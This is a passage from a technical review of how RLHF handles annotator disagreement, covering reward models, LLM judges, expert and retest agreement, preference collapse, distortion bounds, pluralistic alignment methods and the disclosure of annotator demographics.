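| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one convincing example, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the model as a robust and scalable server, while the other was only a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request. In another convincing example, a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and one model answered in 356 words and another in 53.

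Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects what individuals like. Xu and colleagues make the stronger claim that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of contested cases. The table can't support that claim, because its last row counts mistakes in the *responses*, such as invented facts, which one annotator noticed or minded more than another. It has no row for misclicks or skimming, which nobody can detect by reading the two responses afterwards. A difference in length is a possible reason for disagreement, but many uncontested pairs differ in length too. The three coders also disagreed about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

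The share of contested pairs doesn't establish that annotators' tastes differ either. If four annotators had the same tastes but each slipped one time in ten, they would still disagree on 34% of pairs, not far from the 39% contested in MultiPref. Stronger evidence comes from pairs where some annotators *significantly* preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. These made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Slips can produce some of these pairs too, but they are harder to attribute to indifference.

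### What do reward models and LLM judges make of contested pairs?

In principle, a Bradley–Terry reward model can show that annotators disagree about a pair by giving both responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this works on pairs the model has not seen. They trained reward models from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label separately. They then checked whether a small gap between the scores identified the pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

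The reward models did not give contested pairs smaller reward gaps than other pairs. The probability that a randomly chosen contested pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen other pair was between 0.44 and 0.49, even when the models had trained on every label. Guessing would give 0.5. For two much larger open reward models, the probability was 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. The policy therefore gets roughly as much reward for taking one side of a contested question as for giving an answer everyone prefers.

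LLM judges behaved similarly. With a widely used judging prompt that allows ties, the judge picked a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and 74% of those on which they disagreed. It picked a winner in only 43% of the pairs that most people had called a tie, so it could recognise two equally good responses. On HelpSteer2, the judge picked a winner somewhat less often when people disagreed (57%) than when they agreed (65%).

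When people disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. When both responses were refusals, it favoured those that encouraged the user to seek professional help and marked down those that only said the model couldn't comply. In a separate benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found six ambiguous prompts where one model had asked the user for clarification, and that model lost on five of them. A developer who trains a model to ask for clarification, or to refuse when in doubt, can expect it to score lower as a result.

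### Do experts agree more?

Specialists might agree with one another more than crowdworkers do, because they share training and know more facts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mental health. Three certified psychiatrists practised with the rubric together for 90 minutes, then separately rated 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and correctness. Four language models had written the responses to invented messages from people with symptoms such as delusions, compulsions or suicidal thoughts.

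Jafari and colleagues measured agreement by intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses to users with ADHD, but the difference, though statistically significant, was small, at about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

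Much of the disagreement came from consistent differences in standards. On one factor, whether the response made clear the limits of an AI, Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In interviews, C explained that a response earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. More generally, A looked first for possible harm, B asked whether the user would go on to seek help, and C cared most about cultural context.

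Jafari and colleagues argue that more calibration could not fix this disagreement without making experts abandon their clinical philosophies. That seems too pessimistic for the factor with the worst agreement. A developer could state in the rubric whether a response must say it comes from an AI, and psychiatrists A and C would then probably give much more similar marks. The rule wouldn't show which of them was right, but someone has to decide what the product should do anyway. It is less clear what rule would reconcile them on empathy.

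The study also says less about preference pairs than its numbers suggest. The psychiatrists scored each response on its own, and this version of intraclass correlation counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. Two teachers can mark half a grade apart and still put the same essay first. For preference data, the more relevant question is whether experts choose the same response from a pair, and there the evidence is thin:

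- For *EMPATH* (2026), a safety benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, two licensed psychologists agreed on 47% of 17 comparisons, which is what coin flips would give. An LLM judge matched one of them 76% of the time and the other 60%.
- For *PanicToCalm* (2025), three experts compared 50 pairs of counselling responses and agreed moderately, with a chance-corrected score of 0.42. Their majority choice matched GPT-4o's in 88% of cases.

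Seventeen comparisons can't establish much, but together the three studies give no sign that expertise removes disagreement about emotional support, where the effects of a response may take months to appear and the person judging it never meets the patient. The studies don't cover fields where an expert can look up the answer, such as tax law, and experts there might agree far more often.

### Asking the same person twice

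Having the same annotator label a comparison twice helps to distinguish carelessness from a difference in values. If an annotator prefers response A on Monday and response B on Thursday, their values have probably not changed in between, so carelessness is the more likely explanation.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which people contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. The most direct test on preference pairs is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Ten participants compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% for choices they had first called "much better" and 59% for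 those they had called "slightly better".

Participants could also answer "about the same", so in some of the other 24 cases a weak preference may have disappeared rather than reversed. The result comes from only ten people. Even so, it led the researchers to drop slight preferences from their main experiment, which left 291 of the 821 judgments.

Low agreement between annotators isn't, by itself, evidence of diverse values, because people are also inconsistent in their own choices. If two people had identical tastes and each repeated their own choices 68% of the time, as in the retest, they would also agree with each other 68% of the time, since each person's choice would predict the other's as well as the other's own earlier choice would. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 73% of the time, and the Anthropic HH comparison gave 63%. If those annotators were as inconsistent as the ten people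 in the retest, little or no difference in values would be needed to explain their disagreement. This is only a possibility, because the tasks were different and nobody retested the original annotators.

### Did the annotators have a preference at all?

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers should check that the labels record people's preferences before asking how to combine those preferences.

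They draw on two older ideas from the study of surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people, when asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that were close to random. These people had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind, so someone may choose one option yet give a higher score to the other.

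Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether people rated similar prompts consistently, using PRISM's 1–100 ratings and *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of each of 150 prompts, many chosen to be borderline. They used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. They found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

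They went on to classify 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person had given different ratings to an identical prompt and response from the same model. They sorted these into four types, each of which calls for a different remedy:

- Non-attitudes (25 cases). One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude such ratings or give them less weight.
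- Constructed preferences (14 cases). A chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, and one person rated the answer 87 and later 54. It could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader had in mind. The remedy is to ask a better question and interpret the answers with caution.
- Measurement artifacts (4 cases). A chatbot merely repeated the user's question, and somebody rated this 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, presumably without reading it. Here the developer should fix the task or screen the annotators.
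- Genuine but unsettled preferences (1 case). Someone rated a chatbot's agreement with a political statement at 63 and at 85. Developers should keep these ratings and treat differences between people as real.

The distinction is useful, but we can learn little from the proportions. The researchers classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they counted every unstable rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. They call this process interpretive. They also selected the 44 cases for their large gaps, so we can't use them to estimate how often people contradict themselves on exact repeats.

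### How much of the inconsistency is real?

Much of the headline inconsistency comes from prompts that are similar but not identical. In PRISM, pairs were matched by prompt alone. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same response, so in more than half the person was rating two different texts. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues count 24,138 inconsistencies in 43,933 pairs, which is 55% instead of 20%. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to each opening prompt, so much of this larger count probably consists of different answers to one question, which annotators are meant to tell apart.

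In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. According to the researchers' own analysis, the prompts in four of those pairs differ in ways that should change the rating. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details the school keeps about pupils, so a 15-point gap between their ratings may be sensible.

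The paper's best evidence comes from the other three pairs, each of which words the same request in two ways. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

The averages for these three pairs also help test the most common reply to Ghafouri and colleagues, that inconsistency is noise and disappears when developers combine enough labels. For two requests about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the group averages were 48.2 and 49.3, consistent with that reply, because individual differences had cancelled out. The two reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so combining labels did not remove the inconsistency there. The wording had shifted the group's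 ratings as a whole, and asking more people would only have measured that shift more precisely.

### Would removing inconsistent annotators help?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme with how widely they varied across random sets of prompts. They counted a high ratio of the first to the second as inconsistency, rather than checking whether people answered repeated questions the same way.

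The spread of an annotator's ratings within a theme is a questionable measure of consistency, because prompts on one theme can range from innocent to dangerous. An annotator who carefully tells them apart will have a wide spread, while one who rates everything about self-harm at 95 will look consistent. This may partly explain why "consistent" annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency.

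The study simulated panels of five people to see how filtering annotators by consistency affected the verdicts. The majority verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 prompts when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. The published figure of 18.7% seems to combine these two opposite filters, since 17 and 11 add up to 28 of the 150 prompts. Dropping any half of the annotators would change the verdict on some borderline prompts, and a comparison with a random half would show how many.

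A changed verdict may also be no better than the original. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model, and nobody has yet shown that it improves a trained model.

The nearest evidence comes from researchers who defend the standard approach with a better model of noise. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates each annotator's reliability while training the policy. If the current policy implies a 30% chance that the labelled winner is the better response, and the annotator's estimated reliability is 80%, the method treats the label as 63% likely to be correct. If the reliability is 60%, that falls to 39%, and training slightly favours the other response. The method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, by up to 7 percentage points, and also improved results on MultiPref.

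*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the votes on each comparison to set its weight in training. Standard DPO treats a 3–2 vote exactly like a 5–0 vote, while this method gives the 3–2 pair a little over half the weight. The paper reports better results than standard methods.

These results support the view that modelling noise can help developers, and they are evidence against the idea that noise is harmless at scale. Cao and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which adding ten percentage points of label noise could cut a model's win rate by tens of points. But both methods assume that each comparison has one true preference, and they score annotators by how well they match it. An annotator who reliably prefers short answers will therefore look unreliable if most others prefer long ones. Ghafouri and colleagues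 object to richer noise models for much the same reason. They argue that labels from people with no opinion and labels that depend on the wording need different treatment, not different settings of one noise parameter.

For non-attitudes, that objection is weaker than it sounds. If people with no opinion choose at random, their labels pull the score gap towards zero, which is roughly what a reward model should learn about a pair nobody cares about. Collecting these labels wastes the developer's money more than it harms the model. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is reasonable to train on. Their case is strongest when the wording pushes many people in the same direction, as in the reactor pair.

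Researchers can find out inexpensively which problem a dataset has. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5% to 8% of their items a second time, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session, which adds $250 to a $5,000 budget in their example. This would show whether annotators who disagree about a pair each repeat their original choice, but not whether they mean the same thing by "helpful". Rater C, who gave nearly every response a 2 for a clearly stated reason, would probably have no trouble giving consistent ratings in such a test.

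## What is lost when disagreement becomes one reward?

Even if every annotator reads carefully, would give the same answer next week, and disagrees with others only because people want different things, standard training still turns their choices into one score per response and one policy for every user. The policy can then almost always give the response that only a narrow majority preferred, and any record of how much each side cared is lost.

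### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Say 60% of people prefer a short answer, A, and 40% prefer a detailed one, B. The loss is lowest when the reward model gives A a 60% chance of winning, which requires a Bradley–Terry gap of

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

So far nothing is lost, because the gap still encodes the split. The trouble starts when the policy is trained to maximise

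$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{average of } \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Both averages are over the policy's own responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises distance from the reference model.

Moving a little probability from B to A gains $r_A - r_B$ in reward and costs $\beta$ times the difference between the two log ratios. At the best policy the gain equals the cost, which gives

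$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

For any number of responses, the solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model writes A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of A over B are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives A about 98% of the time. DPO aims at the same policy. The table shows how the result depends on $\beta$ and the reference model when A and B are the only responses.

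| $\beta$ | A's share if the reference model gives A 50% | If it gives A 90% | If it gives A 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 93% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 95% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.8% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | over 99.9% | 97% |

The 98% is not obviously a mistake. If everyone cares equally about getting their preferred answer, a policy that always gives A satisfies 60% of people. A policy that matched the 60–40 split would satisfy only 52% on average, because it would give the majority their answer 60% of the time and the minority theirs 40% of the time. Sharpening the split raises average satisfaction, but the minority then almost never gets its preferred answer.

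### Preference collapse

The last column of the table shows a different problem. Most people prefer A, but with $\beta$ at 1 the policy gives it only 1.5% of the time, because the reference model hardly ever wrote it. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a minority's preferences have almost no effect on the policy. They trace it to the reference model and show that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The policy reproduces the split in people's preferences only if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability, which no real language model does.

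Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to see how strongly reference models favor one response over another. The reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length partly explains this, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the text grows.

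That explanation also limits what we can conclude from the finding about minority opinions. A model can express the same opinion in thousands of wordings, each with a tiny probability. A ratio of 99 to 1 between two particular texts doesn't mean that the model expresses one of the two opinions 99% of the time.

Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that the best policy reproduces the reward model's split in preferences. Applying the bonus to all possible text ruined OPT-1.3B's writing. Its perplexity (lower generally means more natural text) was 2,344, compared with 7 under ordinary RLHF. A second version applies the bonus only to responses that the reference model finds reasonably likely. It reduced the divergence between the policy's and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These figures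 measure agreement with a reward model, not user satisfaction, and the 52% above is a reason to doubt that users would be happier.

### Votes don't record how much people care

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but harms the students who needed the information.

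Invented numbers make the loss visible. Answer A leaves the grant out and answer B mentions it.

| Group | Share of users | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Low income | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.94 |

If nobody makes a mistake, A wins 60% of the votes. The gap is again ln 1.5, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy again gives A 98% of the time. Users get an average value of about 0.61, whereas always giving B would give them 0.94. More labels wouldn't help, because the votes are the same as in the example of short and detailed answers, where A was the better choice on average.

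Mistakes can help here by revealing how strongly people prefer an answer. People probably make more mistakes when they hardly care, and in the three-day retest of ten people, strong preferences were more stable than slight ones. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing the answer they value more by a margin $d$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-sd})$, where a larger $s$ means fewer mistakes. With $s$ at 5, high-income students choose A only 62% of the time, while low-income students choose B 99% of the time. A then gets 38% of the votes and B wins. A wins only when $s$ exceeds about 16. Removing mistakes from the data can therefore remove its only information about how strongly people prefer an answer.

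### A third response can change the winner

With more than two responses, a single reward doesn't necessarily follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average chance of beating the others.

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so its Borda count, or average win rate, is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its Borda count is 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A, and it would have ranked A first if C had been left out of the comparisons.

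This also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 0.4 and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this, a well-known weakness of the Borda rule.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can score each response independently. Real reward models are trained on only a few responses per prompt and have to generalise from other prompts, so they follow the rule only roughly. The result also depends on how many people label each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. If each of the three pairs had one label, and each label matched the majority, A would win twice, B once and C never. But a single annotator from this population would often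 side with the 40%, so the majority in the dataset might differ from the majority in the population.

The single reward often ranks responses in the right order. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that it ranks them by their average value if individual tastes vary around that average independently and in the same way for every response. This condition is plausible for two explanations of the same fact, but it fails for the Pell Grant, where opinions of A vary far more than opinions of B.

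They don't conclude that strong feelings should always count for more. The Borda rule usually gives extreme values less weight than an average would, and they note that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How large can the loss be?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as a ratio. They divide the highest average value that any permitted policy could give users by the average value that the trained policy gives them. In the Pell Grant example, this is 0.94 divided by 0.61, or about 1.55. A method's distortion is the largest ratio it can produce across all populations.

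Their analysis covers a single prompt with unlimited comparisons. Each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with the same $s$ for everyone. If each person labels only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

This is 1.08 when $s$ is 1, 2.5 when $s$ is 5, and 5 when $s$ is 10. It grows with $s$ because people who make fewer mistakes reveal less about how much they care.

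The proof uses a population in which a small minority values one response at 1 and all others at 0. The majority values that response at 0 and the others very little. Gölz and colleagues choose the sizes of the two groups so that every pair of responses splits the vote evenly. The minority's favourite has the highest average value, but no method can identify it from these votes.

RLHF's distortion can exceed this minimum. When the penalty is too weak to matter, the distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 when $s$ is 5. When the limit on how far the policy can move is binding, the distortion can grow exponentially with $s$. That happens when most comparisons involve a response that the reference model almost never writes. The policy's choice is then between two other responses, which the reward model can rank wrongly because it learned about them mainly from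 comparisons with the first. A dataset of other models' responses, such as UltraFeedback, could have this problem. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can get when the compared responses come from the reference model itself.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does not use a single score. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote. This method always achieves the minimum distortion.

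These losses are all worst cases, and the one test on human ratings found much smaller ones. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They derived one error-free choice per person from the ratings, trained on those choices, and used held-out ratings to measure how well each method served six overlapping groups, such as age groups and coffee experts. For the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, although the theory gives no guarantee for error-free choices. Picking coffees at random did better for that group, at 1.12. Training on everybody's choices improved the average result for the whole population but made several groups worse off.

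### Do people accept more than one answer?

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing a single winner discards good answers as well as minority tastes. Its opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so either year can be a sensible answer.

In one study, 20 Malaysian participants judged language model responses to 107 prompts based on Malaysian online discussions. Each prompt had three responses from different models. Three participants marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. A procedure that keeps one winner per prompt would discard the other acceptable responses.

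Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted responses, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore shows that people found most of the answers good enough. It isn't evidence that they judged the answers from different cultural viewpoints, although some of their written reasons suggest they did.

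Dropping a second acceptable answer does not necessarily hurt anyone. For one prompt, about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted the winning answer, which gave practical advice, and two also accepted a more balanced answer that lost. Giving only the winning answer would still have given all three an answer they accepted, though users would have seen less variety.

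Chua and colleagues also report that picking a winner for each prompt distorts which response seems most popular. The response labelled A won 57 prompts and B won 36, although participants accepted B slightly more often overall. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so A's lead may be largely due to how ties were broken.

The researchers describe the study as a diagnosis, not an estimate for Malaysia. The sample is small, and three people per prompt give a very coarse majority. The researchers trained neither a reward model nor a policy, so the study can't show what RLHF would have done with these judgments. The yes/no question still exposes a weakness of pairwise labels. Someone who likes both answers but is forced to choose leaves the same record as someone who finds the answer they rejected unacceptable.

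### Scores that record disagreement

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic HH, mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without labeling which was which. They gave the model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful response above the safe one.

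An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. The best version of the new method did so in 32% of pairs when it compared average scores, but in only 13% when it compared scores near the bottom of each response's range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Comparing scores near the bottom of the range means judging a response by the people who like it least. This works well for jailbreaks, but it would favour bland answers to harmless questions where tastes differ.

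A range is hard to learn from one label per comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar method on their contested pairs. It identified them only slightly better than guessing, and its accuracy at predicting preferences on MultiPref fell to 53%. Their own version learns from several annotators' labels, including ties and the strength of each preference, and it kept the usual accuracy of 66%. Given one strongly contested pair and one other pair, it picks out the contested one 62% of the time, while ordinary reward models do so less than half the time. It is still a weak detector, and it needs expensive repeat labels. A developer who finds a contested pair also has to decide what the policy should do about it.

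### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate reward model for each group of annotators, then improves the policy for whichever group it currently serves worst. The method finds the groups without labels by assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining each model on its annotators, and repeating until the groups stop changing.

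They tested it on Tulu2-7B, an open model, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups with different tastes. The table gives results for one of three such pairs. The win rates are against the untrained Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
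| One reward, groups 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| One reward, groups 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | | | 58% | 60% |

Once one group outnumbers the other two to one, a single reward model predicts the minority's choices no better than guessing. At ten to one it does worse than guessing, because it has learned the majority's opposite preferences.

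The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF fixes this is weaker. It seems to have learned from equal numbers of annotators from each group, so the fair comparison is with the first row, where the minority's win rate was 52%. The test used 50 prompts, so the eight-point improvement amounts to about four prompts. GPT-4 also served as both the annotators and the judge.

Optimizing for the worst-off group would work very well in the Pell Grant example. The policy would mention the grant 91% of the time, and both groups would get a value of 0.91. In the example of short and detailed answers, however, the policy would give each kind of answer half the time, and average satisfaction would fall from 60% to 50%. The method also protects a tiny group as much as a large one, whatever the tiny group wants.

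A more basic problem is that comparisons alone can't show which group is worst off. Adding 10 to all of a group's scores doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, but it makes the group look much better served. The developer therefore has to choose a common scale for the groups, and that choice partly determines which group the method protects.

### Different answers for different users

A chatbot doesn't have to compromise between users if it is given each user's taste. In the example of short and detailed answers, the best single policy satisfies 60% of people, while a policy that adapts to each user's taste satisfies everyone.

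Brodkey and colleagues train one policy that takes a user's groups into account, even when the groups overlap. On the coffee ratings, it cut the worst group's distortion from 1.28 to 1.08. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played readers who rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, and the worst group's distortion fell from 1.36 to 1.07. In both tests, the policy chose from a short fixed list, and neither test trained a language model. The developer has to define the groups in advance and know which groups each user belongs to during both training and use. For the same guarantee, a group that makes up 1% of users also needs about ten times as many annotators in total as one that makes up 10%.

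Modeling individual users makes data even scarcer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, considers a separate model for each user infeasible because each person supplies so few comparisons. Researchers instead treat each user's tastes as a mix of a few shared components, and estimate a new user's mix from a handful of choices. This should work for common differences, such as a preference for short answers, but less well for people with unusual tastes.

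Ding and colleagues proved that a developer who spends a labelling budget to maximise average label quality can leave one group badly represented, even when the same budget could have met every group's minimum. Weighting the groups can fix this, but the developer has to choose the weights.

### The case for one default policy

A developer still needs a default policy, because a chatbot often knows nothing about the person asking. Some rules should also be the same for every user. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that a shared set of non-negotiable objectives should take priority over preferences, even though this would rule out many preferences people have. Zhang and colleagues mention more modest rules, such as refusing a request if any users think the model should refuse.

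A default also doesn't have to be the majority's favourite. Always mentioning the Pell Grant gives users an average of 0.94, and nobody gets less than 0.9. Knowing each student's income would raise the average only to 1. Most of the loss in that example came from choosing the default by majority vote, and a better default would avoid it without personal data. Personalisation helps much more when no single answer suits everyone, as when some users want short answers and others want detailed ones.

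Sometimes one answer can serve both sides. A chatbot can give both 1957 and 1963 and explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that, for ambiguous prompts, an LLM judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.9 to those that asked for clarification.

To find a good default, developers could instead ask annotators whether each answer is acceptable. If people accept any answer they value above 0.5, 60% would accept the answer that leaves out the grant, and everyone would accept the one that mentions it. Ratings could also work, because Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained to predict them learns the average value of each response. But this depends on people using the scale in the same way, and the psychiatrist who gave nearly every response a 2 on one factor used it differently. A yes/no question leaves less room for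 such differences, though people can still have different standards for what is acceptable.

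## Whose preferences do the datasets record?

A default that a developer picks from votes or ratings depends on who supplied them. A skewed pool of annotators can change which of two responses wins only if the majorities of different groups prefer different responses. Suppose 60% of younger people and 45% of older people prefer response A to response B. If 70% of annotators are younger, A gets 55.5% of the votes and wins. But if only 20% of users are younger, only 48% of users prefer A, so B should have won. If 52% of older people preferred A, A would win with any mix of ages.

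### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper describes its annotators in some detail. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) compiles what that paper and later documents from five companies disclose. OpenAI hired about 40 English-speaking contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. About 53% were Southeast Asian and 17% American, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. OpenAI selected them partly for how often their rankings matched those of its own researchers.

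The annotators for Anthropic's HH dataset all lived in the US. About 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. Anthropic kept the most prolific workers and did not screen them for agreement, hoping to get more diverse data.

Later documents contain much less information about annotators. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 describes tests of annotators' grammar, reading and handling of sensitive topics, but not how many annotators Meta hired or where they lived. OpenAI published nothing further about its annotators for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic wrote only that it works with several platforms that manage data workers. Chalkidis found nothing about annotators for Alibaba's Qwen or Google's open Gemma models.

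Secrecy is one explanation. Chalkidis adds that companies now write mostly about new capabilities, and that model-generated data has replaced much of the human data. The audit doesn't cover models released after September 2025.

Academic researchers, by contrast, have begun to report more about their annotators. In the papers surveyed by *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), the share giving the total number of annotators rose from about 50% in 2018–2021 to 68% in 2022–2025, and the share that left out how they recruited annotators fell from 13% to 8%. As a result, most of the evidence on whether the annotator pool matters comes from datasets that researchers built to study the question. Nobody outside the companies can check whether those findings hold for the data behind commercial chatbots.

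### Changing whose ratings count

Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's 1,500 participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They matched their UK and US samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries with quotas that gave each world region similar weight. The participants still skewed White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English.

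Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, values and wishes for a chatbot. They then held about six conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider that didn't show the numerical score. The top-rated model continued the conversation, and the participant rated two versions of each later reply.

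To rank the 21 models, Kirk and colleagues imagined a walker who moves from model to model, more often towards models that win comparisons. A model's score is the share of time the walker spends there. They then recalculated the ranking for particular groups:

- With only US participants, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places from its overall rank.
- With only participants from Asia, a small Llama model fell seven places.
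- With only participants from Africa, Mistral 7B rose seven places.

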